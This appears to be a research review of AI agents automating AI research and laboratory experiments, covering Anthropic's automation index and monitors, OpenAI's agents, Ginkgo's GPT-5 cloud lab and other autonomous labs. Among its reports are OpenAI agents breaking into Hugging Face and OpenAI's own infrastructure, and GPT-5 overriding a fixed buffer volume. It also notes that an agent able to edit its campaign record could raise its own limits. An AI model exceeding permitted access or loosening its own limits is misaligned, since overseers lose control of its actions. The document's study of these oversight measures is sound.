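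Chen and colleagues also tested which resources the agents needed by removing one at a time from runs on sycophancy. Without the shared forum, the share of the gap that the agents closed fell from 23.3% to 17.1%. Without the literature survey, it fell from 29.4% to 20.7%. Removing internet access made no detectable difference. Each figure comes from a single run, so the evidence is weak, but it suggests at least some research agents don't need internet access, which is one of the riskier kinds of access.

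### Ideas from 28 human researchers

For comparison, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety research. Each person had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures and had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The team implemented each idea as its author described it, trained the model three times and scored the results the same way as the agents' methods.

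The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model usage, excluding GPU costs, while the researchers received $150 an hour.

The comparison favours the agents because they saw a score after every attempt and could try about 150 methods, while the researchers submitted an idea and never saw how it did. The highest of 150 noisy scores will also tend to be slightly inflated by luck. Anthropic's example is deception, where the agents closed 85% of the gap and the researchers 20%. The 85% averages the best methods from several runs, while the 20% averages all six human ideas. When Anthropic compares the best method with the best human idea, the agents' advantage on deception shrinks to about 20%. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest, and suggest that agents could find promising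 methods for people to refine.

They also tested whether human ideas make good starting points. In 30 runs, the agents received one human idea with instructions to implement it faithfully, improve on it, and abandon it only if something else clearly worked better. In another 30 runs on the same failures and models, the agents chose their own direction. The two groups reached similar scores. Giving five agents five different human ideas didn't help either.

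This result may differ from that of the April experiment, where different starting directions helped a great deal, because the August agents began with a survey of the literature and may already have had enough good ideas to start from. Both August groups read that survey, which is mostly a record of human ideas, so the experiment tested only who should pick the first one. On a well-studied problem with a reliable score, a human PI can apparently leave that choice to the agents without getting much worse results. This may not hold for a problem that nobody has written much about.

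### Training a stronger model

Chen and colleagues then used a weaker model to train a stronger one. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had received some alignment training but not most of the alignment training Anthropic gives a commercial model. Sonnet 5 had to reduce all ten failures at once. It could write training data but could not change the training method. The team rejected any solution that made one of the failures significantly worse, made the model refuse more harmless requests, or made it more likely to notice that it was being tested.

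In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions. The best used about 2,400 training examples and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score, against 72% for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. This is impressive for so little data, but Sonnet 5 optimized directly for the score from Petri, a program that tests models in simulated conversations, and the 65% is also a Petri score, whereas Anthropic's full training has to cover much more than these ten failures. The team also did not test whether the improvement would survive further training on other tasks.

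Sonnet 5's access was also unusual because it was shaping a future commercial product, while other agents in the study mostly worked on small models that anyone can download. Its job was still narrow, and people still decided whether to release a model.

### What "leads" means in Anthropic's index

In September 2026, Anthropic published its R&D Automation Index, an estimate of how much of its own AI research and development Claude does. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI, the organisation behind the Erdős benchmark. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* and Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, describe the main levels:

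- AL0: AI plays no part.
- AL3, "collaborates": AI does large parts of a task under close human direction.
- AL4, "leads": AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.
- AL5: AI works without people, from identifying the problem to putting the solution into use.

In August 2026, 26% of the work was at AL4, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and no area that Anthropic measured had reached AL5.

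In this index, "leads" describes how much of a task Claude carries out after someone has asked for it. A person who leads a research project normally also decides what it is for. An agent could do all its work at AL4 without choosing a project or using any compute that a person had not assigned, so the 26% is not the share of Anthropic's research that an AI directs. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* uses the stronger verb "drives" for the same figure, which makes the figure easy to misread.

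Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. According to Mint, the models worked from Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that using AI to judge AI-made work is risky and that no standard method exists for such measurements. Rating errors alone are unlikely to explain a change as large as the one between February and August, but the exact figure is less certain.

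In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any moment on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor checked every action before it took effect and blocked about one in 47,000. With more than a billion decisions that month, this comes to over 20,000 blocked actions. A later check flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which people reviewed about 50. These checks look for dangerous behaviour, so a wasteful but harmless experiment could pass all of them.

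Anthropic also reported that in one week of July, about 6% of its compute for AI research and development went to safety work. For the part of that research that AI itself carried out, the share was about 12%. Anthropic warns that compute is an imperfect measure of its effort on safety, because some safety research needs more human time than processor time.

### OpenAI's research intern

In the same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of building an AI "research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI also said it aimed to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. People still set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale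 up, pause or release a system.

By mid-August, OpenAI's median researcher was using more than $600 worth of models a day at the prices customers pay, and the top tenth were each using more than $7,000 worth. For every eight-hour day of human work, agents did the equivalent of 3.1 such days. Experiments per researcher were also at their highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, although the company had more compute available by August.

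Humans still intervened at least once in more than half of the tasks that the agents completed successfully and that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI used another AI agent to judge which tasks had succeeded, so this figure has the same weakness as Anthropic's ratings.

OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by type of work, using categories from Epoch AI. The "Decide" category covers what to work on, what to continue and where to allocate resources, which is most of what a research director does. OpenAI found that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what its agents wrote. This fits the claim that people make those decisions, but it isn't strong evidence, because the amount of text is a poor guide to importance. A decision to cancel a project can take one sentence, while the code for one experiment can run to thousands of lines. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*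 addresses this more directly by comparing the next steps that people and models chose.

Both companies describe systems that carry out tasks for people. Neither the "leads" level nor the research intern requires authority to allocate compute between projects or increase the total. However, the agents have some control over how many of them run, because a researcher's agents can create extra agents, called subagents, which OpenAI includes in its count of agents running at once.

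### Taking compute back

A company that gives its agents compute should also be able to withdraw it. OpenAI had to do so in the summer of 2026, after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. On July 20, after discovering that agents had also compromised its own research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service that runs its training environments. It later restored the service with much tighter restrictions.

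For two weeks, OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from scores on its attempts) on its latest models intended for release. Some other work resumed earlier under stronger controls. Compute used for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams adapted to the new rules.

People at OpenAI could therefore cut off compute from their most advanced systems, even when doing so considerably disrupted their own research. They acted only after the agents had exceeded their permitted access, so the shutdown is better evidence that people could take resources back than that the original limits worked.

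Another restriction followed on August 7, when OpenAI found early signs that GPT-6 Astra might have critical hacking abilities. Work on Astra had to move to more secure environments. Over the next week, the number of GPUs assigned to models of Astra's class fell by a further 59.2%, while the number assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall.

These percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the GPUs in the workloads that OpenAI analysed, and that total use fell by only about 2%. OpenAI's researchers had mostly moved their experiments to models without the new restrictions. Taking compute away from one model limits what people can do with that model, but it doesn't necessarily slow the research program. Slowing the whole program requires limiting total compute or controlling where the freed compute may go.

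OpenAI's managers made these decisions themselves. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wanted AI companies to slow down voluntarily and called for mandatory safety rules.

### How the companies set agents' quotas

Wen et al. and Chen et al. were reporting experiments, so they list the resources their agents had. Nothing as specific is available for the thousands of agents in daily use. *Research acceleration* does not explain how OpenAI sets an agent's compute quota, whether an agent can ask for more, who would approve the request, or how many subagents the agent may start. The press reports on Anthropic's index leave the same questions open. An agent might use its researcher's quota, have its own, or join a queue, and these arrangements would give it quite different amounts of discretion.

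*Measuring AI R&D Automation*, a paper by researchers outside the companies (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), proposes indicators that companies could measure, including the capital share of research spending, which is the part spent on things like compute rather than wages. A rising capital share would show that machines were doing more of the work but not who had authority over them, so a useful disclosure would also need to include the rules for granting and increasing compute quotas.

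METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that measures AI capabilities, spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, and published its report on November 5, 2026. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes that METR's researchers disagreed on some points.

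METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, human researchers remained in control and used AI mainly as an assistant. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes METR as saying that fully autonomous contributions might soon play a larger role. If METR is right, AI agents can speed up research considerably while people still direct it. This is some of the best evidence so far that useful research doesn't require an AI with authority over its own resources, although it comes from a company whose human staff already had plenty of compute to give.

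The public version of the report doesn't establish how that compute reached the agents. METR saw data on training compute and on spending on agents over time, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Globaia's summary of the report says that, before METR had reached any conclusions, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. He accepted that leaving them out made METR's work harder to check, and said that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks.

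## GPT-5 in Ginkgo's cloud laboratory

Laboratory research needs chemicals, instruments and people to look after them, as well as compute. In 2025, OpenAI connected GPT-5 to a cloud laboratory in Boston owned by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. Over six months, GPT-5 designed experiments and the laboratory's robots carried them out.

The aim was to lower the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, a way of making proteins without growing living cells. Scientists break open bacteria, collect the lysate (the liquid containing the cells' protein-making machinery), and mix it with DNA encoding the protein they want, an energy source and other chemicals. Researchers can make and test a protein quickly this way, but the ingredients are expensive and affect one another in ways that are hard to predict. An automated laboratory can run thousands of reactions in the time a human team might run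 dozens, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026), so the expense matters more there.

GPT-5 had to minimise the cost per gram of superfolder green fluorescent protein, which glows green. Joy Jiao, who leads life sciences research at OpenAI, explains in Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* that experimental designs in biology are usually hard to judge because there is no single right answer. Here, the glow showed how much protein each mixture had made, so GPT-5 got a score for every mixture, much as PrimeScientist does for every program.

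### One plate from design to data

The experiments took place in plastic plates with 384 small wells. Each well held a reaction of 20 microlitres, less than half the volume of a drop of water. Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, describe how a plate passed through the system:

1. GPT-5 writes a structured text file that specifies 78 different mixtures, each repeated in four wells. These take up 312 wells and leave 72 for controls and for samples with a known amount of the protein.
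2. A validation schema, which is a set of rules written as code, checks the file. A design that breaks a rule goes no further.
3. Ginkgo's software converts an accepted design into a run on Catalyst, the program that controls the laboratory's instruments and schedules their work.
4. The instruments fill the plate. Each instrument sits on its own cart with a robotic arm, and a track carries the plate between carts. One machine puts 2 microlitres of a standard buffer into each well. Another adds the reagents that GPT-5 chose, with 11 microlitres of space for them. Other steps add 2 microlitres of DNA and 5 of lysate.
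5. The plate stays at 30°C, usually for 20 hours, while the mixtures make protein.
6. An instrument measures how brightly each well glows. Software compares this with the known samples to work out the grams of protein per litre.
7. The results go back to GPT-5, which looks for patterns, writes a laboratory notebook entry and designs more plates.

GPT-5's part of a cycle took about an hour. Incubation alone took about 20 times as long, so a faster model would have saved very little time.

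### Six rounds in six months

| Round | Plates | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 146 | GPT-5 designed recipes from what it had learned in training, without examples or earlier results. |
| 2 | 32 | GPT-5 used the results of round 1. |
| 3 | 64 | Staff began adding reagents that GPT-5 had suggested. |
| 4 | 48 | GPT-5 got internet access, a computer, more detailed data and the paper describing the record recipe. Staff improved the DNA and lysate. |
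| 5 | 62 | The set-up stayed much the same. |
| 6 | 128 | The team scored GPT-5's reasoning before choosing which designs to run. |

GPT-5 designed these 480 plates. The whole project used more than 580 plates, tested about 36,000 mixtures and produced almost 150,000 measurements. The last three rounds took only two months. The published counts of mixtures for each round don't add up to the subtotal given for all six rounds, so the plate counts and overall totals are more reliable.

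The cheapest recipe made the protein for $422 per gram, 40% less than the previous record of $698, which Olsen and colleagues at Michael Jewett's laboratory at Stanford University had reported in August 2025. The new recipe also made 27% more protein per litre. Ginkgo now sells a reaction mix based on the work.

The $422 figure comes from follow-up tests that staff did by hand in 2-millilitre tubes. The same recipe made 3.04 grams per litre in tubes but only 0.29 in the 384-well plates, probably because less oxygen reaches the mixture in a plate. GPT-5 searched for recipes using the plates, so its search took place under quite different conditions from the headline result. Another of its recipes cost slightly more in tubes, at $430 per gram, but made 0.72 grams per litre in plates. The older recipe's reported yield in plates is about 0.25 grams per litre.

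### Who controlled what

| Resource or decision | What GPT-5 could do | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | work towards it | chose the protein and the cost target |
| Recipes | choose reagents and amounts for each mixture | set the rules for every plate |
| Reagents | use those on the list and suggest others | bought, prepared and loaded them, and decided which to add |
| DNA and lysate | use what staff supplied | made both, and improved them after round 3 |
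| Number of plates | produce designs on request | set a target for each round |
| Instruments | submit designs for one fixed procedure | wrote the procedure and monitored the machines |
| Internet and computer | use both from round 4 | decided when to allow them |

GPT-5 was allowed to use the laboratory for one kind of experiment and to decide how to divide the 78 places on each plate among recipes. It had no authority to increase its own access or resources. It directed research in the narrow sense that it chose which experiments to run within the project. Reshma Shetty, a co-founder of Ginkgo, told Buntz that staff from the two companies had discussed several possible problems before choosing this one (*A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark*, 2026). They also decided which parts of the experimental design to leave to GPT-5.

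The choice of goal limited how useful the answer was. The team tried one of the best recipes on twelve other proteins, and only six showed up on a gel, a standard laboratory test for protein. A more sensitive test detected nine. In *Ginkgo co-founder Reshma Shetty on autonomous labs, AI-designed experiments* (Buntz, 2026), Shetty says that GPT-5 would have found a different answer if the team had asked it to optimise for a range of proteins. GPT-5 could not itself choose to accept a higher price for a more general recipe.

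Ginkgo Bioworks (2026) announced the result as the work of an AI system with "minimal human involvement". This fairly describes the experimental design, but less so the whole project. GPT-5 had no authority over the people who did or monitored the laboratory work. Of the paper's 52 authors, eight prepared batches of lysate, seven made the DNA, five mixed the stock solutions, eight loaded and unloaded the machines or did experiments by hand, and six monitored the laboratory remotely. (One person did two of these jobs.)

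In the first round, wells with the same recipe gave very different results, and GPT-5 pointed this out in its notebook. It couldn't inspect the liquids or change how Ginkgo prepared them, so staff had to find the cause and fix it. They tested the stock solutions by hand, diluted some so that the machines could dispense them more accurately, and changed others that were forming solid particles. The typical variation within a plate fell to 17%, from more than 40% on some early plates.

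Smith and colleagues kept GPT-5 from writing the instructions for the instruments, although agents in some other laboratories do this, because they wanted it to work on biology rather than debug robot procedures. The restriction probably did little harm here, because nearly every plate went through the same steps. It would do more harm in a project where the best next experiment might need a different instrument.

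### The validation schema

The schema was the main limit on GPT-5's access to the laboratory. It had three parts, each of which checked a different level of the design:

- The *plate* part checked the layout, including the position and number of the controls.
- The *sample* part checked that each mixture appeared in the required number of wells.
- The *reagent list* part checked that each chemical was available and that the machines could dispense the requested volume.

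Nexus, the accounting program in Scientist World, limits only how much compute an agent uses, while Ginkgo's schema also limited what the experiments could contain. From round 4, GPT-5 could read about any chemical on the internet, but it could only put chemicals from a short approved list into a well. OpenAI acknowledges that a model able to improve laboratory procedures may have implications for biosecurity. The list is useful for safety because it limits what such a model can make, even if the model knows how to make other things.

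The checks rejected bad designs before any robot ran them, so each rejection wasted almost nothing. The team generated twice as many designs as it needed for each round because some failed the checks. Without the schema, some of those failed designs would have wasted reagents and possibly a day or more of instrument time.

Of the 480 plates the laboratory ran, the team found two with fundamental design flaws. On one, GPT-5 tried to override the fixed 2 microlitres of buffer to make room for more reagents, which pushed the total volume above 20 microlitres. Jiao, apparently describing the same plate, says that when the team offered GPT-5 new reagents, it tried to fit in as many as it could and set the amount of water to a negative number. Technicians noticed the problem but ran the experiment anyway, at a slightly larger volume. The team then added a rule to the schema to prevent the error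 from recurring.

The harm was trivial, and nothing suggests that GPT-5 was trying to evade a control. Still, it went past a resource limit in pursuit of its goal because nobody had written a rule that would stop it. A similar gap in a limit on temperature or hazardous chemicals could be serious. The technicians' response also shows that a person who sees a broken rule may let the experiment go ahead if the consequences look minor.

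The other flaw was a unit conversion error. GPT-5's code divided by a million instead of a thousand, and the laboratory ran a plate on which every well contained only glucose and ribose and none made any protein. The design passed the checks because it was physically possible. A rule requiring certain ingredients in every mixture would have caught the mistake, but it would also have ruled out deliberate tests of whether a recipe could do without them.

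Two of the 480 plates were flawed, or about 0.4%. This is the error rate of GPT-5 and the schema together. GPT-5's error rate alone would have been higher, because the 0.4% leaves out every design that the schema rejected.

### Asking for new reagents

In round 2, GPT-5 began using its notebook entries to suggest chemicals that weren't on the list. It made so many suggestions that staff asked it to rank them. It proposed more than 20, with a reason for each and a range of concentrations to try. Staff bought those that suppliers sold and added them to the list for round 3 or round 4.

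Requesting reagents was the closest GPT-5 came to increasing its own resources. It had no money to spend, and people decided whether to grant its requests. Ginkgo's staff could tell fairly easily whether a request was reasonable, because each one was for a particular chemical with a stated purpose. Extra reagents also add very little to an AI system's general power, because they have far fewer uses than money or compute. Acetyl phosphate, for example, is useful mainly for supplying energy to a reaction.

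Some of GPT-5's suggestions were good. The reactions need nucleotides, the building blocks of RNA, and the ready-to-use form (nucleoside triphosphates) was a large part of the cost. GPT-5 proposed using a cheaper form, nucleoside monophosphates, which the reaction can convert to triphosphates. It proposed this before it received the paper by Olsen and colleagues, who had independently made the same substitution central to their record recipe. Several other chemicals it asked for, including glucose, potassium phosphate and adenosine, were in at least one of the six best recipes.

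GPT-5 was less good at predicting which chemicals it would use. It used the new reagents sparingly in round 3 and used them more only in round 4, when it also had better data and the literature. Nicotinamide was missing from its ranked list but appeared in all six of the best recipes. GPT-5 gave up nothing by asking for a reagent, so it had little reason to request only what it needed most. A limit on the number of requests, or a price for each, might have produced a more useful ranking, but it could also have discouraged some of the ideas that worked.

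The main omissions were enzymes, the proteins that speed up chemical reactions. Nine of the 20 entries on GPT-5's ranked list called for at least one added enzyme, including three of the top four. Its first choice was polyphosphate with an enzyme called polyphosphate kinase, which together could regenerate the reaction's energy supply cheaply. Suppliers didn't sell most of the enzymes on the list, so the team left them out. Catalase was available, and one of the six best recipes uses it. The team could perhaps have made some of the others, since it was already making its own DNA and lysate, but this would have taken staff time. Nobody knows whether any of the missing enzymes would have lowered the cost further, and GPT-5 couldn't find out unless someone agreed to make them.

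### Waiting for an incubator

GPT-5 shared the laboratory with other projects. Michigan Public's *Scientists are teaching AI-powered robots to run lab experiments* (2026) describes a screen showing a colour-coded schedule of each robot's tasks for the day. GPT-5 had no influence over this schedule. When the laboratory was busy, plates sometimes stayed in the incubator for up to 30 hours instead of the intended 20. When the usual incubator was unavailable, some sets of plates spent six hours in a different one that shook them.

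These differences make recipes harder to compare, because a mixture that incubated for ten extra hours may have made more protein for that reason alone. The controls on each plate only partly correct for this. In the first three rounds, GPT-5 received only protein yields, so it could not allow for the delays. From round 4, the team also sent it the actual incubation times, records of dispensing errors and the batch numbers of the reagents. Smith and colleagues do not estimate how much the irregular timing affected the results.

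Giving GPT-5 the authority to reserve an incubator would have shifted the delay to someone else's experiment. An AI system that directs one project is badly placed to judge whether its own plates should come first. Telling GPT-5 about the delay is a far smaller concession and may recover much of the lost information.

Ginkgo owns the laboratory and decides who gets more time on it. It opened the service to outside customers on 2 March 2026, with prices starting at $39 per run. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* explains that users submit an experiment and receive a cost estimate before deciding whether to go ahead. If the user were an AI agent, this would be a convenient point to require a person's approval, since that person could see both the experiment and its price before paying. Ginkgo has since offered free time on the laboratory, which now has more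 than 70 instruments, to research teams in a US government programme. GPT-5 was in no position to buy time on the instruments or to get it free from Ginkgo.

### How much of the saving was due to GPT-5

The largest improvement came in round 4. In that round, GPT-5 gained access to the internet, a computer with data analysis software, the paper by Olsen and colleagues, and much more detailed results. Staff also switched to a new DNA template and a better lysate. Smith and colleagues attribute the improvement to all of these changes together. Their experiment can't show how much each change contributed, or how well GPT-5 would have done in round 4 with the old materials.

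Olsen and colleagues' recipe cost $1,676 per litre. The new one cost about $1,280 per litre, based on the published figures of $422 per gram and 3.04 grams per litre. Roughly half of the reduction in cost per gram therefore came from a cheaper mixture and half from a higher yield.

Most of the saving on the mixture came from lysate and DNA, which made up more than 90% of the cost of the older recipe. The new recipe used 25% lysate by volume, down from 30%, and a little over half the concentration of DNA. These two changes appear to account for about $330 of the $390 saved per litre. In the standard procedure, the machines put the same amounts of lysate and DNA into every reaction, so GPT-5 apparently did not choose them recipe by recipe. GPT-5 contributed by finding reagents that gave a high yield with less of these expensive ingredients, but the yield also depended on the quality of the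 lysate and DNA, which people had improved.

Smith and colleagues took the older recipe's cost and yield from the paper by Olsen and colleagues. Making the older recipe with Ginkgo's improved lysate and DNA and testing it alongside the new ones would help to show how much of the difference is due to the recipe rather than the materials.

Buntz reports that Jewett called the new recipe "broadly similar" to his own and said it was difficult to know how much his laboratory's published work had helped GPT-5. GPT-5 proposed using cheaper nucleotides before it received the paper. This is the best evidence that it had useful ideas of its own, but one good idea doesn't show who deserves credit for the 40%.

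All the authors were current or former employees of OpenAI or Ginkgo, which paid for the work. Ginkgo also sells its robotic carts and laboratory services, so both companies benefit if people attribute the result to an AI model working in an automated laboratory. The paper describes what staff did fairly openly, and the team has published the code for the schema.

It is unclear how well this arrangement would work for more ambitious research. Smith and colleagues compare their project to what the philosopher Thomas Kuhn called "normal science", meaning work on problems within an accepted framework. Andrew Beam, the chief technology officer of Lila Sciences, a company that develops AI for scientific reasoning, argues that most Nobel-level discoveries depend more on intelligence than on the number of experiments. In his view, brute force can produce a slightly better drug but not the next breakthrough.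 His company sells an alternative, but the distinction is reasonable. A fixed list of reagents and a single procedure were enough to search for a cheaper mixture, but they would not suit a scientist who suspected that the procedure was wrong.

### An AI model as "principal investigator"

The team usually had more valid designs than it could run and needed a way to choose among them. It tried three:

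- In rounds 1 to 3, another language model played a "principal investigator". It read each design and GPT-5's justification for it, criticised them and gave a score.
- In rounds 4 and 5, the team chose at random from the designs that had passed the schema.
- In round 6, the team graded GPT-5's reasoning against a list of criteria that human experts had written. The criteria rewarded thorough analysis and a variety of mixtures.

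The result was inconclusive. The "principal investigator" had given high scores to some of the designs that produced the best recipes and low scores to others. Costs also kept falling in rounds 4 and 5, when nobody was scoring designs. This suggests the scores were not essential, but the other changes in round 4 could easily have hidden any harm from dropping them. A fairer test would choose half of each round's plates by score and half at random.

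The title also overstates the model's role, because the model only ranked designs, and people had already set the number of plates. If its rankings were no better than chance, that would be discouraging for AI review of experiments before they run, but it would be little evidence about whether a model could do the rest of a principal investigator's job. Random choice may also have worked well here because every candidate design came from the same model and had already passed the schema.

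### A contest on the same robots

Jewett objected that the comparison between GPT-5 and his laboratory was uneven. Robots had run about 30,000 tests of GPT-5's recipes, while his students had run 1,231 by hand. He wanted to know whether people or AI agents would find the better recipe if both could use the robots.

The Information's *Inside the Drama Behind a Biology Contest* reports that Ginkgo's chief executive, Jason Kelly, spent months planning a competition between a leading scientist and OpenAI's latest models. Jewett was originally going to compete alone against OpenAI's agents. In September 2026, Ginkgo opened the competition to any scientist, partly because it did not want to add to scientists' anxiety about AI. *AI杀入科学家“主场”！*, a Chinese-language report by 张, gives a start date of mid-October and describes three stages, each with a different protein. The first is the green protein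 that GPT-5 worked on. The later ones are harder, and teams will also have to show, for example, that the protein has folded correctly.

Each team gets the same list of chemicals and can add up to ten of its own without asking for approval of each one. GPT-5 did not have this freedom in the original study. The cap also forces each team to decide which ten chemicals matter most, so OpenAI's agents can no longer ask for more than 20 and leave the choice to Ginkgo's staff.

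## AI systems that operate laboratory instruments themselves

GPT-5 chose what went into Ginkgo's wells but did not write the machines' instructions. Some other AI systems write those instructions or send commands to an instrument while it is running. They can change the procedure as well as the recipe, which gives them more scientific freedom and more ways to waste samples or damage equipment.

An AI system with complete control of an instrument may lose that control when its booking ends. Its authority in a laboratory therefore depends on what it can do during a session and on who decides when it gets one.

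### AutoDNA

AutoDNA is an automated laboratory for DNA experiments at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. A user types a request in ordinary language, and a group of language-model agents plans and runs the experiment. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering*, describe the process:

1. The Experiment Planner, which coordinates the work, drafts possible procedures with help from an agent that searches the literature.
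2. The planner consults a Reagent Manager agent and drops any procedure that needs chemicals the laboratory doesn't have.
3. A Program Developer agent turns the procedure into code for the instruments.
4. A Hardware Executor agent schedules the code, runs it and checks the results.
5. If the results fall short of the user's goal, another agent suggests reasons and the planner revises the procedure.

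The Program Developer first reads each instrument's technical documents and reduces its functions to a few simple services. For a thermal cycler, which heats and cools samples, these are one command to set the temperature and another to start. The agent wrote working code for a genetic test with these services, but only vague pseudocode without them. It also determined that the tubes had to be closed during heating, and corrected its code where it had left out the step of adding a reagent.

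In a harder task, the agents had to improve a method for building DNA strands one letter at a time, with a high yield in as little time as possible. They compared two washing buffers, added a surfactant and raised the concentrations of the enzyme and other ingredients, which brought the yield above 98%. They then tried shorter reactions, but stopped when the yield fell. On an eight-letter test sequence, the average yield was 97.7% per step, comparable to a published result that people had optimised by hand. At that rate, about 83% of strands would be complete after eight additions.

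The longest run stored data in DNA and read it back. It took 162.9 hours (nearly seven days) and 9,365 hardware steps on 25 instruments. The agents recovered the data from all 78 strands, and people only replenished reagents. The planner reused the synthesis procedure from the earlier task, so this run is better evidence of reliable operation than of good research decisions.

Wu and colleagues don't describe an approval step between the user's request and the instruments, or explain how a person would stop a run. The limit on reagents also depends on an AI agent, whereas Ginkgo's validation schema used fixed rules. But an agent can't use a chemical the laboratory doesn't have, and the people who restock the laboratory decide what to buy.

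### Human review before each run

Researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, took a more cautious approach with AutoLabs. This system turns a scientist's description of an experiment into instructions for Big Kahuna, an automated workstation that prepares and processes chemical samples. A person reviews the instructions before the workstation runs them.

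R&D World reports that the team tested 20 versions of the system on five experiments, running each version ten times. The experiments ranged from a simple calibration sample to a timed synthesis spread over several plates. The final version's instructions loaded successfully every time for the first four experiments, with occasional problems on the fifth, but the physical robot fully carried out only two of the five. Successful loading means that the machine accepts the instructions, which is a much easier test than completing the experiment.

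AutoLabs also checks its draft protocol by giving it back to a language model, with or without a checklist. The checklist helped with the order and form of the steps. Checks without one were better at finding wrong chemical amounts but sometimes added unnecessary steps.

AutoLabs produced significantly better results when an expert systems engineer worked with it, but the engineer still missed some errors, including a missing stirring speed and an unintended delay that ruined a timed experiment. When non-experts answered the system's questions, the results were less accurate than when it worked alone. Approving a finished protocol is a different task from answering questions, but a non-expert would probably struggle with that too. The person approving protocols needs to understand the machine, and their time may be as scarce as time on the machine.

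### One approval for a whole campaign

Requiring a reviewer to approve every run limits experiments to the hours when the reviewer is awake. In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026) tested an alternative at the University of Toronto, in which a researcher approves a set of limits once and an agent works freely within them.

The agent ran a liquid chromatography-mass spectrometry instrument, which separates the chemicals in a sample and identifies them partly by mass. The task was to find which of six oxidants, each tested in four amounts, made the most of an orange dye compound from a simple starting chemical. With four controls, the experiment used 28 wells on a plate. The agent proposed the reactions, and chemists reviewed them.

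Before the campaign, the agent drafts limits on the goal, the measurement method, the volume and number of injections (samples put into the instrument), and which wells it may use. The researcher approves these and separately switches on the agent's ability to act. Each request then goes through a series of checks:

1. The agent's software confirms that nobody has pressed the emergency stop, that the agent has permission to act, and that the request is within the campaign limits.
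2. The server confirms that the sample exists and belongs to a project the user may access.
3. A program beside the instrument checks that the method is on an approved list, the queue has room and the instrument is available.
4. After submission, the software looks for launch failures. The laboratory's own safety interlocks stay in force throughout.

At one point the researcher sent no messages for 8 hours and 27 minutes, during which the agent submitted 13 wells and analysed 16 results. The campaign produced usable data from 26 of the 28 wells, and the agent identified the other two as probable failed sample transfers. It ranked potassium permanganate as the best oxidant. Three chemists agreed with its identification of the product, and a test against a pure sample confirmed it.

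The software refused 12 of the agent's requests in the first 52 minutes, including one to inject a sample before the researcher had allowed it to act. A person could bypass the limits more easily. About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher asked for every well to be measured and raised the limit from 20 injections to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the change was made directly in the campaign record, outside the approval procedure.

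The researcher had the authority to increase the budget, so the change did no obvious harm. But it shows that an agent able to edit the record containing the limit could raise its own limit. The campaign used exactly 20 injections. Another 12 took place outside the campaign and didn't count towards the limit, including 11 before the campaign was approved.

Because the agent measured every well, it could choose only the order and which measurements to repeat. To test whether it could choose wells sensibly, Liu and colleagues replayed the stored results with various injection limits. The agent reached the best well at about its seventh injection, while random picking would have taken 14.5 on average. Whenever the limit allowed at least eight injections, enough to measure less than a third of the plate, the agent correctly named that well as the best. This was a fairly easy case, because the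 best permanganate well gave more than ten times the product of any other oxidant. Telling apart two similar oxidants would need more injections, including repeats.

### Choosing the next question

At the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, robots make and test new materials overnight, including battery materials. If a rack jams, a sample spills or an ingredient runs out, the work stops and a graduate student gets an alert. *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026) describes students logging in from bed to check the cameras and try to fix the fault. An AI agent interprets the results and proposes the next round of experiments, while people set the direction of research and decide what to test next.

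Stopping for mechanical faults doesn't protect against bad science, because people can misinterpret the results even when every robot works perfectly. In 2023, the A-Lab team reported that it had made dozens of new materials within days. The paper later needed a correction, after outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims.

A yeast laboratory at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden gives AI a larger part in choosing what to investigate. It uses an updated version of Eve, a robot scientist that Ross King developed for drug discovery. The team gave the system information on the yeast's genome and metabolism and on earlier studies. *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026) reports that the system can identify promising biological questions, recommend experiments, evaluate the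 results and revise its ideas.

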